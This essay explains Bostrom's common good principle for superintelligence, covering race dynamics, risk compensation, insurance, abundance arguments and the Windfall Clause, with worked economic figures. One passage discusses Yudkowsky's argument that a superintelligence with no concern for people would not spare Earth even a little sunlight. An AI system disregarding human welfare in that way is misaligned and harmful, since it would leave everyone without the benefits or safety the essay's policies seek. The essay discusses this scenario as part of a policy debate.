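# Sharing the wealth of superintelligence: Bostrom's common good principle and the windfall clause

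## The common good principle and the first reasons for it

The common good principle is a moral norm that people should develop superintelligence only for the good of everyone. Superintelligence means general artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He attached a practical suggestion to it, the windfall clause, under which a firm promises in advance to give away any profits beyond some enormous sum.

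The debate is about the transition, the period in which superintelligence arrives and takes over most economic work. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume that cheap machines will be able to replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and that the economy will grow far faster than it does today. They then ask what would follow. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, about $81 trillion in 2017. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of wealth adds less to a person's welfare than the one before, so a thousand dollars helps a poor farmer far more than it helps a billionaire.

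### A race, and a norm to soften it

Bostrom came to the principle through a worry about racing, in the "Collaboration" part of chapter 14 (pp. 246–254). He imagines several projects close to superintelligence, where the first to finish will gain far more than the rest. He scores each team by its capability, a mixture of raw ability and luck, minus a penalty for its safety precautions. A team that skimps on safety moves up the ranking, which gives its rivals a reason to skimp too, and all of them end up taking more risk than they would without competitors.

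Teams in a race may still invest in safety. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that a team gains nothing by winning if it wrecks the world, so it will often accept a lower chance of winning to reduce that risk. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the same guide, also doubted that such a simple model fits the AI industry. Customers may reward careful firms, and some safety work improves the product, in which case caution is less of a disadvantage than the penalty term implies.

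Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which each lab keeps the gain from arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. On Gan's averaged measure, the contest for commercial leadership explains 65 percent of the gap between the two cases, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. A scheme that made winning less lucrative would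 therefore address a large part of the problem, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also argues.

Some weak laboratory evidence suggests that people race in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a two-player race in which a safe move gained one step and an unsafe move gained one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players chose the unsafe move more often when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it. The risk in the game also fell on the player who took it, whereas the danger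 in Bostrom's race falls on everybody.

Bostrom's remedy is collaboration. Rivals who cooperated could spend more on safety, move more slowly and trade ideas about control, and he expected outcomes to be more equal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists secrecy among the harms of racing because it makes public debate about the dangers harder. Few governments will join a grand international project until they think superintelligence is important, but the parties will find it easier to agree early, while none of them knows who stands to gain most. Bostrom also thought such a project might need almost unattainable security. He therefore looked for a form of collaboration that could start without a formal treaty and would not speed up AI. He settled on the norm that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with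 widely shared ethical ideals.

Bostrom describes the windfall clause in a single paragraph of the book. A firm would distribute its profits to shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. Everything above the ceiling would go to all of humanity, either evenly or by some other universal moral standard. A trillion dollars was about 1.2 percent of gross world product in 2017. A firm that earned $3 trillion would keep $1 trillion and give away $2 trillion, or roughly $250 for each of eight billion people. Bostrom thought firms could promise this at almost no cost, since any one firm is extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling and managers and investors ordinarily ignore chances that small. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, later developed the idea into a full proposal.

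Bostrom suggested a parallel rule for states. If one state's GDP passed some very high fraction of the world's, say 90 percent, it would share out the excess. This rule is much gentler than the one for firms, since a state with 95 percent of world output would give up only five percentage points and keep the other 90.

Bostrom expected responsible people and organisations to adopt the norm voluntarily at first, and legislators to write it into laws and treaties later, with precise requirements that outsiders could check. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to all labs, but it is uncertain whether rivals will bind one another even loosely. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, commits six American companies to safety controls and audits: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. The accord has no penalties or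 limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Arguing with people who disagree about fairness

Someone who does not share Bostrom's ethics may ask why they should accept the norm. Bostrom and colleagues answer with what they call a "vector field" approach. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift a person's views on policy, whatever those views were before, without defending any one theory of justice. If a person now gives economic equality the weight X, and superintelligence would bring special circumstances Y, then the person should give equality the weight f<sub>Y</sub>(X), and the task is to work out the function f. The name comes from mathematics, where a vector field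 attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way superintelligence should move a person who holds that position.

The function might add something to everyone's X. It might also change which kinds of inequality matter to people who value equality. If every ideology needed its own mapping, f would be only a lookup table and the method would be useless. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give A and B more reason to attack each other, but they can't recommend that both do so.

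The method identifies directions of change but no endpoint, and some people may not change their position at all. An argument that multiplies the weight a person gives to fairness has no effect on someone who gives it none, but an argument from self-interest can persuade that person too. Bostrom and colleagues use both kinds of argument. Besides their argument from vast wealth, they give three reasons for sharing that hold whatever the size of the gains: risk compensation, reshuffling and insurance.

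### Compensation for a danger that everyone bears

Superintelligence might kill people who had no part in building it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She shares the risk, so fairness requires that she receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. Their more general Risk Compensation Principle says that policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others expose to danger, especially where nobody could make up for the harm afterwards because the victim is dead or the culprit cannot pay. They also caution that a society could discourage useful experiments by charging innovators for the risks they impose without ever crediting them for the benefits they spread.

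A "commensurate" gain might be one that leaves the girl no worse off on average. Let p be the chance of disaster, L the welfare she loses in a disaster, and G the welfare she gains otherwise. She is no worse off on average if (1 − p)G ≥ pL, so G must be at least p/(1 − p) times L. That is a ninth of L at a 10 percent chance of disaster, equal to L at 50 percent, and three times L at the 75 percent in Gan's scenario. But in a disaster she loses her life, and each extra dollar adds less to her welfare than the last. If the welfare that money can buy has a ceiling, then above some level of risk no share of the profits would be enough.

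Critics can object that the compensation reaches her only in the futures where she needs it least, since she gets nothing if the transition kills her. Defenders can reply that the payment is for exposure to the risk, like a miner's danger money, which he also draws only while he survives. That is a fair answer to a complaint about how people divide the gains but a poor one to a complaint about consent, because the miner took the job and the girl never agreed to the risk. Payments that began before the transition would partly meet the objection, because they would reach her in the bad futures too, at least for a while. A windfall clause that waits for a firm's success would not provide these early payments.

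### Reshuffling, and insurance behind the veil

The second consideration is that superintelligence may change how wealth and power are distributed. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, where fewer people hold more, from permutation, where people change places in the ranking. They think extreme versions of both are more likely during the transition than in ordinary times, though they don't predict either. Incomes already vary more among owners of capital than among wage earners, and machines that replace labour would shift income towards capital. The first developer might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. Automated surveillance could let a regime stay in power without public support. Even careful investors could not fully hedge against these changes, because many start-ups and private companies are closed to outsiders and a new industry may take off before anyone can buy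 in.

Anyone who dislikes such shifts, or expects to lose from them, has a reason to want continuity. This is a weaker argument for sharing with everyone than it looks, because although continuity counts against concentration, its resistance to permutation protects people who are rich now. If a lottery reassigned everyone's wealth, the poor would gain on average. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who favour redistribution want less inequality, and have little interest in seeing a few of the poor swap places with the rich. That is true, and it means the argument for sharing rests on the objection to concentration.

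Of the reasons for the common good principle, insurance depends least on morality. The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own place in it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the present generation really is behind such a veil, because nobody is sure when, where or by whom superintelligence will be developed. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), the psychologist Joshua Greene says the point of agreeing early is to declare that the technology is not a private good "before we know who really has it".

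Take two parties with equal chances, where the winner will get 99 units of wealth and the loser 1. Each can expect 50 on average. Under logarithmic utility, a standard way of modelling diminishing returns in which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare, the expected welfare of the gamble is

½ ln 99 + ½ ln 1 ≈ 2.30,

which equals the welfare of a person who holds √99, or about 10 units, for certain. An equal split gives each of them 50. Both would gain by agreeing beforehand to share, even if the scheme wasted half the money. The same reasoning applies to power: most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives and a nine-in-ten chance of controlling none.

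The veil of ignorance about who will build superintelligence is thinner than it was in 2014. The signatories of the White House Accord include the best-known American developers, and a villager in Azerbaijan can be quite sure that she will not build it herself. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that superintelligence was less likely to be built in some places than in others. How much this weakens the argument depends on the odds. If one of the two parties has a 90 percent chance of winning, the gamble is worth 99<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 62.5 units, to the favourite and only about 1.6 to the other. The favourite will refuse an equal split, but both parties do better than the gamble under any deal that gives the favourite between 62.5 and 98.4 units. Under these assumptions, the favourite accepts an equal split until its chance of winning passes about 85 percent.

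So as the veil thins, the bargain becomes less equal well before it becomes impossible. This result depends heavily on the assumption about utility, however. A party that cares only about its average payoff turns down an equal split as soon as its chances exceed one half, and a firm whose investors have spread their money widely may come close to that. A worse problem is that the insurance argument covers only people who might win. Six front-runners who don't know which of them will come first have a reason to insure one another, but that uncertainty gives them no reason to include eight billion others who have nothing to put into the pool. The case for including the girl in Azerbaijan has to rest on the risk she bears.

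Delay makes agreement harder still. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* predicted that everyone would favour the common good principle beforehand, but that nobody who gained an advantage would share it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that before a clear leader emerges, sharing deals can often raise safety without lowering firms' expected payoffs. According to *AI arms race*, a post about the formal race model that Bostrom developed with two colleagues, the danger in the model grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

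### How the norm spread

Bostrom's wording soon reached the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference at Asilomar in California. The last of the 23 principles is almost a copy of his norm, but adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Another principle is that the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly, and a third is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The list has 5,720 signatures, and GeekWire reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was among the early signatories.

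Agreement on that scale was easier because the wording is so vague. *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) notes that such principles can mean anything from "giant internet companies should not get all the benefits" to a claim on behalf of every person. Bostrom had judged the vagueness worth accepting at the start.

OpenAI went further in its 2018 Charter. It committed to using any influence over artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all, and declared that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also pledged that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing and start helping, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter is looser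 on equality than OpenAI's filings for 2016 and 2017, quoted by Fortune (2026). The filings aimed for benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", while the Charter mentions only broad distribution. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, keeps the mission of benefiting all of humanity and adds a promise to resist the concentration of power. It omits the fiduciary duty and the pledge to help a rival. Neither it nor the Charter commits OpenAI to sharing a particular portion of its profits.

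## Why a small share might be enough for everyone

Unlike risk compensation and insurance, the last argument that Bostrom and colleagues give for sharing works only if the gains from superintelligence are enormous. They call this situation "cornucopia", and their argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence multiplies the world's output many times over.
2. Most human wants show diminishing returns, so a limited amount of wealth goes most of the way towards meeting them.
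3. A tiny fraction of the new output would therefore be enough to make everyone rich.
4. That fraction actually reaches everyone.

The argument needs its last premise to show that everyone *will* be rich, not just that everyone *could* be. Even with that premise, it does not show that the distribution would be fair.

### How much growth it would take

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which 5 percent of world GDP pays every person a basic income of $40,000 a year. With the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the payments would cost

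7.6 billion × $40,000 ≈ $304 trillion a year,

so world GDP would have to be twenty times that, or about $6 quadrillion. From the 2017 figure of $81 trillion, or $128 trillion after an adjustment for lower prices in poor countries, that means growth by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. In 2017, 5 percent of GDP would have paid each person only about $530.

An economy that grows at a constant rate g takes ln(M)/ln(1 + g) years to become M times larger. At 3 percent a year, growth by a factor of 50 to 75 takes roughly 130 to 145 years. At 30 percent, it takes about 15 or 16. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, thinks output could double every year or even every month once computers can run emulations of human brains. Six doublings, or growth by a factor of 64, would then take between six months and six years.

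The target looks a little closer today, mostly because of inflation. With about 8.3 billion people and a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, the target is now $6.6 quadrillion, or 55 times current output. But an income that buys what $40,000 bought in 2018 would now be a little over $50,000, and paying that to everyone from the same share would require an economy about 70 times its current size.

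Economists and AI developers disagree widely about how fast AI will make the economy grow. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, and by only 3.5 percent in a "rapid" scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. So the disagreement is mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

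Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, explain how AI could advance very fast while growth stays modest. They accept that growth becomes explosive in a textbook model once machines replace labour, because a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra machines can produce. But this requires automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on machine-made goods. If those goods become cheap and people spend their money on human care or scarce materials instead, slow growth in those sectors limits overall growth. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

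Moll has also staked $40,000 on a related prediction. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) pays the optimists, who include the philosopher William MacAskill, if US GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The optimists put up $60,000 against $240,000, so they break even on average if the chance of such growth is one in five, and both sides could therefore think it unlikely.

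Growth is much faster in other models and forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15 percent a year. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks. Moll and Imas quote the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth of 30 percent or more is possible within a decade. They also quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year.

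Most of these figures are for the United States or other rich countries. The table shows how long it would take to reach the $40,000 target if the whole world grew at each rate.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Years until output is 55 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | 2.5% | 162 |
| The same economists, with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 117 |
| Baseline in Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 82–102 |
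| Extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues | 15% | 29 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 15 |
| Douglas | 100% | 6 |

The first premise is about how large the economy becomes, not when, so the low forecasts do not refute it. Moll and Imas explicitly leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100. But at their baseline rate, most adults alive today would die before 5 percent of GDP could pay for the $40,000 income. The economy would also have to change how it produces things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that the world lacks the resources to make thirty times as much in the way it does now.

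### Why a little generosity goes a long way

Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can almost fully meet it. Ending hunger is resource-satiable because each person can eat only so much, whereas a wish to build as many monuments as possible could always use more resources.

Foreign aid shows what happens to such values as wealth grows. When a poor state gives 0.1 percent of its GDP, the gift changes little. But a state might become so rich that 0.1 percent of its GDP would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Giving that much rather than nothing would then matter immensely, though raising the share to 10 percent might hardly matter. This would take much more growth than the basic income does. If an excellent life costs $40,000 a year, the state would need a GDP of $332 quadrillion, nearly 2,800 times that of the whole world today.

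Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a social planner who cares mostly about what shoppers want and only slightly about animals. While people are poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. If a ban would cost each shopper a fixed sum c per year, then under logarithmic utility a shopper with income Y would lose about c/Y in welfare. If the planner gives the animals' interests a weight w on the same scale, she bans factory farming once Y exceeds c/w, or never if w is zero. A planner who cares a tenth as much about animals waits until incomes are ten times higher, which is a little over three more doublings.

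The result depends on the cost staying fixed while incomes rise. If a ban always cost shoppers the same percentage of their income, growth would never change the planner's decision. Bostrom and colleagues add that the weaker value must compete with stronger ones only for resources, and that nobody should directly oppose it. More wealth can pay for stray dog shelters, for example, but it cannot resolve a dispute between people who want to ban a practice and people who want to keep it.

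Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small positive number. Suppose that 0.1 percent of output is enough for everyone, and compare a guaranteed 0.1 percent with a fifty-fifty chance of 10 percent or nothing. The gamble is fifty times more generous on average, but half the time it leaves people with nothing. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that when wealth is this abundant, preventing zero generosity matters more than raising the average. They suggest that this could be done if many actors with different values each kept some influence over the future, or if a single dominant actor were at least slightly generous.

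They also appeal to moral uncertainty. A ruler who thinks a moral view has even a small chance of being right can satisfy its modest demands by giving up a tiny share of the wealth. This argument gives selfish people no reason to share, but it may persuade people who have some doubts about their own values.

### Beaches, extra years and copied minds

Growth cannot multiply everything people want. Some goods are positional, meaning their value depends on having more or better than others, and growth cannot let more people come first. Fine land is scarce too. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect quadrillionaires in an automated economy to bid up the price of the most beautiful beach in the world, but to ignore ordinary houses around Kansas City. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres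 of pasture in Montana. For some time, then, scarcity would affect special places much more than basic shelter.

Relative poverty would be harder to escape. If $40,000 per person is 5 percent of output, then the average income is $800,000. A person living on the basic income alone would have a twentieth of the average, as someone living on about $720 a year does today. She could afford good food and medicine, but richer people would outbid her for things in limited supply, such as beachfront land.

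Bostrom pointed out another problem in *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 28* summarises. Extra wealth adds little to a rich person's welfare partly because he has no time to enjoy it. If wealth could buy more years of life, the second million might be worth nearly as much as the first. This weakens the argument mainly on the giver's side, since an owner who could turn his whole fortune into extra centuries of life would notice the loss of 5 percent. People who receive a share would still be much better off. In the very long run, there may also be plenty for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity could reach 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> stars, so one star for every living person would take less than a hundred-millionth of them.

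Future digital minds are a bigger problem for this argument, because they might have moral status, and therefore a claim to a share, and computers could copy them very quickly. Each time the number of claimants doubles, the economy must also double to keep each share the same size. If one digital mind and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber today's humanity after 33 days. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to child support in rich countries, where the state supports children whose parents cannot. That system would soon collapse if parents could have any number of children. Unchecked copying might similarly reduce average income to near subsistence, which economists call a Malthusian outcome.

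One suggestion is that anyone who creates a new mind should first set aside enough money to support it. Society could also allow some minds to be created without this endowment, provided the population grew no faster than the economy. A scheme could instead limit payments to humans, which would preserve the $40,000 calculation but might exclude most of the beings whose welfare matters. The third premise therefore depends on population policy as well as growth.

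### Cheap does not mean willing

Even if sharing means giving up almost nothing, somebody has to want to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default, makes this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce its energy by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

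Commenters replied that Arnault does give to charity. One put the total at about $100 million, a little under 0.1 percent of his wealth, or about one cent for each person on Earth. Another thought that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky answers that the analogy covers only a mind with no interest at all in the goal, and that it makes no difference to such a mind how few resources the goal would take.

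Bostrom and colleagues would agree, since this is their planner with a weight of zero. The disagreement is about how hard it is to get above zero. In a follow-up session with the hosts of the Bankless podcast, published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that making an AI care about people a tiny bit is the same problem as making it care completely. He compared it to running Windows 11 on a computer for only a small fraction of the time, which still requires programmers to write all of Windows 11. If he is right, epsilon-magnanimity is no easier for AI designers to achieve than full concern for people. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose view comes up in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, thinks that superintelligences might care about people a little anyway.

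The case is different if humans control the machines, because most people already care about others to some degree. But donors choose their own causes, so some generosity could still leave many people out. Another commenter observed of an earlier version of the analogy that Bill Gates gives away a great deal of money but will not give it to you in particular.

### Who would own the machines

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that the owners of capital receive about 30 percent of the world's income and workers receive the rest. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Total income would also rise enormously, so even a small investment could grow into a fortune, but many people have no investments.

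Trammell and Patel explain that inequality is limited today because capital needs workers. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate more capital, the return on each machine falls and wages rise. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, so this limit would disappear. Wealth is already unequal in the United States, where about a quarter of people have no net wealth. The richest 1 percent hold 54 percent of the public stock that American households own, and the poorest half hold 1 percent.

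The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. American incomes before redistribution have a coefficient of 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push the coefficient to around 0.95. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because poor countries have grown by giving modern equipment to underused workers. Natural resources would not make up for this, because they account for only about 5 percent of the world's income.

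In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. Investors stop adding capital once the return is too low to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting, and fast progress speeds up depreciation by making last year's machines obsolete. Workers might therefore keep a sizeable share for a long time.

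Workers can also gain while their share falls. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share drops from 60 to 45 percent, but total wages still rise if output grows by more than a third. Full automation could be much worse for workers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario, drawn from earlier work by Korinek and Suh, in which wages collapse while the economy grows by 18 percent a year. Workers would then become rich only if they owned capital or received transfers.

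The transfers need not be large. If all income went to capital, a 5 percent tax on it would pay for the $40,000 income. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the Karger survey, economists expected a universal basic income to lower US labour force participation by 2 percentage points. That drop would matter little if machines did the work. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also finds that a very small tax would be enough, as long as people stay in control and can enforce it.

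Trammell and Patel worry about enforcement because investors can move their money abroad. If capital earns 5 percent a year and investors make all their new investments in a country with lower taxes, that country takes around a decade to build up twice as much capital as its rival. If capital earns 100 percent, it takes one year. But they are worried about taxes high enough to limit inequality. A 5 percent tax gives investors much less reason to leave, so a government might be able to guarantee everyone a good income even if it could not stop fortunes from diverging. Sharing wealth between countries is harder, because a tax that American voters impose for their own benefit does not help the girl in Azerbaijan.

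Mowshowitz has a more basic doubt about whether human property rights would survive among superintelligent machines, which might come to own most of the capital. He also argues that if people without capital have neither useful labour nor military importance, any transfer to them is charity, even when a government makes it.

### When everyone is rich but not equal

Even if the money does reach everyone, Patel finds it hard to justify a future in which ordinary people have $10 million a year and the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page own galaxies. Mowshowitz would gladly accept that future if it were politically stable. Cornucopia cannot settle this dispute, because epsilon-magnanimity requires only a minimum for everyone, which that future provides. People who think that those who shared the danger deserve a proportionate part of the gains may want far more than 5 percent.

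Inequality could also threaten the income floor. Mowshowitz, who does not object to unequal wealth in itself, concedes that great wealth tends to turn into political power. Owners who received 95 percent of the world's income might be able to stop paying out the other 5 percent, and the people who lived on it would have little power to make them resume.

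## The Windfall Clause: what a firm would owe and who would receive it

One way to keep rich owners from backing out of sharing is to have them commit before they are rich. *The Windfall Clause*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, turns Bostrom's suggestion into a contract. Signing is voluntary but legally binding. They call a firm that signs a signatory, and the body that receives and spends the money a distributor. A windfall means annual pre-tax profits of about 1 percent of gross world product (GWP) or more, and they found no firm in history that had earned that much.

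A fixed ceiling like Bostrom's trillion dollars becomes stricter as the economy grows. In the $6.6 quadrillion economy that could pay everyone $40,000 a year, a trillion dollars would be only 0.015 percent of output. The same fraction of today's economy is about $18 billion, which many large companies earn. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore measure profits as a percentage of gross world product. They also use graduated rates, like income tax brackets, because a firm that loses every dollar above a ceiling has no reason to earn more.

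### The windfall function

The windfall function sets how much a signatory owes. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this one as an illustration and think the ideal version might look very different.

| Part of annual pre-tax profit | Share the firm owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% of GWP | 20% |
| Above 10% of GWP | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so earning more never leaves a firm poorer. The 1 percent rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20 percent rate is just below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent. The small early payments also have a legal purpose, because a firm that has paid for years will find it hard to argue that it never meant to be bound by the contract. They also give the distributor practice before the sums become huge.

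O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect GWP to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes:

- nothing on its first $268 billion;
- 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or about $24 billion;
- 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The firm would owe a total of $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. That is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018, but the same firm would owe $4 trillion under a $1 trillion cap on its profit.

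Split equally among today's 8.3 billion people, $488 billion comes to $59 each. The $40,000 income needed 5 percent of world output, and a single signatory would have to earn about 16.4 percent of GWP to owe that much under this function. Two equal firms sharing the same profit would together owe only 2.9 percent of GWP. Twenty would together owe 0.14 percent, because none of them would reach the 20 percent bracket. The function therefore collects far less from a competitive industry than from a single firm with the same total profit. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it for extreme concentration, and expect governments to need other policies for other cases.

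One reader, commenting on an introduction to the proposal by Strad (2025), calls the function "way too mild" and a top rate of 50 percent "way too low". The objection has some merit, since a firm that earns more than a tenth of world output has few competitors left to fear. But federal tax limits how far the rate can rise for American firms, because they can deduct gifts only up to 10 percent of their taxable income. At the 50 percent rate, a signatory in the top bracket would keep roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar, and at a top rate much above 80 percent it would lose money by earning more.

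The 20 percent middle rate matters more than the top rate in most cases. The firm in the $5 trillion example doesn't reach the top bracket, and even a firm with profits equal to 10 percent of GWP would give away only 18 percent of those profits. If the middle rate were 40 percent, the firm in the example would owe $952 billion instead of $488 billion.

### Alphabet and Nvidia cross the first line

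When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their proposal, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits above 0.1 percent of GWP. Apple, the most profitable technology company, made about $60 billion in 2018, when that threshold was $86 billion.

At least two technology companies have since passed it. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts world GDP at $118.35 trillion for 2025, so the line is about $118 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $129.0 billion from its operations that year and $29.8 billion from other sources, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia earned $141.5 billion before tax in the year to January 2026, according to *Income Taxes*, a note to its accounts. The last column of the table applies the illustrative function to these profits, as if both companies had signed.

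| Company | Latest annual pre-tax profit | Share of GWP | Payment under the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $158.8 billion | 0.134% | $405 million |
| Nvidia | $141.5 billion | 0.120% | $231 million |

Alphabet's payment would depend on what counts as profit. Its other income included $24.1 billion of gains on shares. Most of these gains were on shares in private companies, and most were on shares it had not sold. Without the $24.1 billion, Alphabet would still be above the threshold but would owe only $164 million. A real contract would have to specify whether gains on unsold shares count.

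Nvidia's annual figure is already out of date. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports an after-tax profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026, about double that of a year earlier. Four such quarters would total $261 billion, or 0.21 percent of the $123.6 trillion that the IMF (2025) projected for world output in 2026. The payment would be about $1.4 billion. Nvidia would need nearly five times that profit to reach the 1 percent line. It would get there in a little over two years if its profits kept doubling annually, but very few companies of its size could sustain that growth.

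Nvidia is also an awkward fit for the proposal, which is aimed at firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall, because it mostly sells chips to those firms. If suppliers end up with most of the profits from AI, a clause signed only by AI developers will not raise much money.

### What it costs to sign

Bostrom thought the promise would cost firms almost nothing, and O'Keefe and colleagues put a figure on it. They suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning the $5 trillion from 2060 onwards, and that it would then owe $488 billion every year forever. They discount future payments at 10 percent a year, roughly what internet software companies pay to raise money. Their calculation is

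0.01 × $488 billion × (0.9<sup>41</sup> + 0.9<sup>42</sup> + …) ≈ $649 million.

This slightly misapplies the discount rate. At 10 percent, a payment of $1.10 next year is worth $1 today, so each year of delay should divide the payment by 1.1. Multiplying by 0.9 shrinks it too fast, and over 41 years the error builds up. The usual method gives

0.01 × $488 billion × (1/1.1<sup>41</sup> + 1/1.1<sup>42</sup> + …) ≈ $1.1 billion.

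The argument still holds after the correction. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their $649 million estimate of the cost of signing with the $414 million (in 2010 dollars) that the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. But the cost of signing is a single sum covering all future payments, whereas Gilead's figure covers one year. A promise to give $414 million every year would cost about $4.1 billion calculated the same way, nearly four times the corrected cost of signing.

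The assumptions about probability and timing matter far more. O'Keefe and colleagues chose 2060 because AI researchers in an earlier survey had given 2061 as their median date for AI that outperforms people at every economically relevant task. They did not calculate the cost for a firm that expects to succeed sooner, but this is easy to do with the corrected formula.

| Chance of the windfall | Years until payments begin | Cost of signing today |
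|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $1.1 billion |
| 1% | 10 | $21 billion |
| 20% | 41 | $22 billion |
| 20% | 10 | $414 billion |

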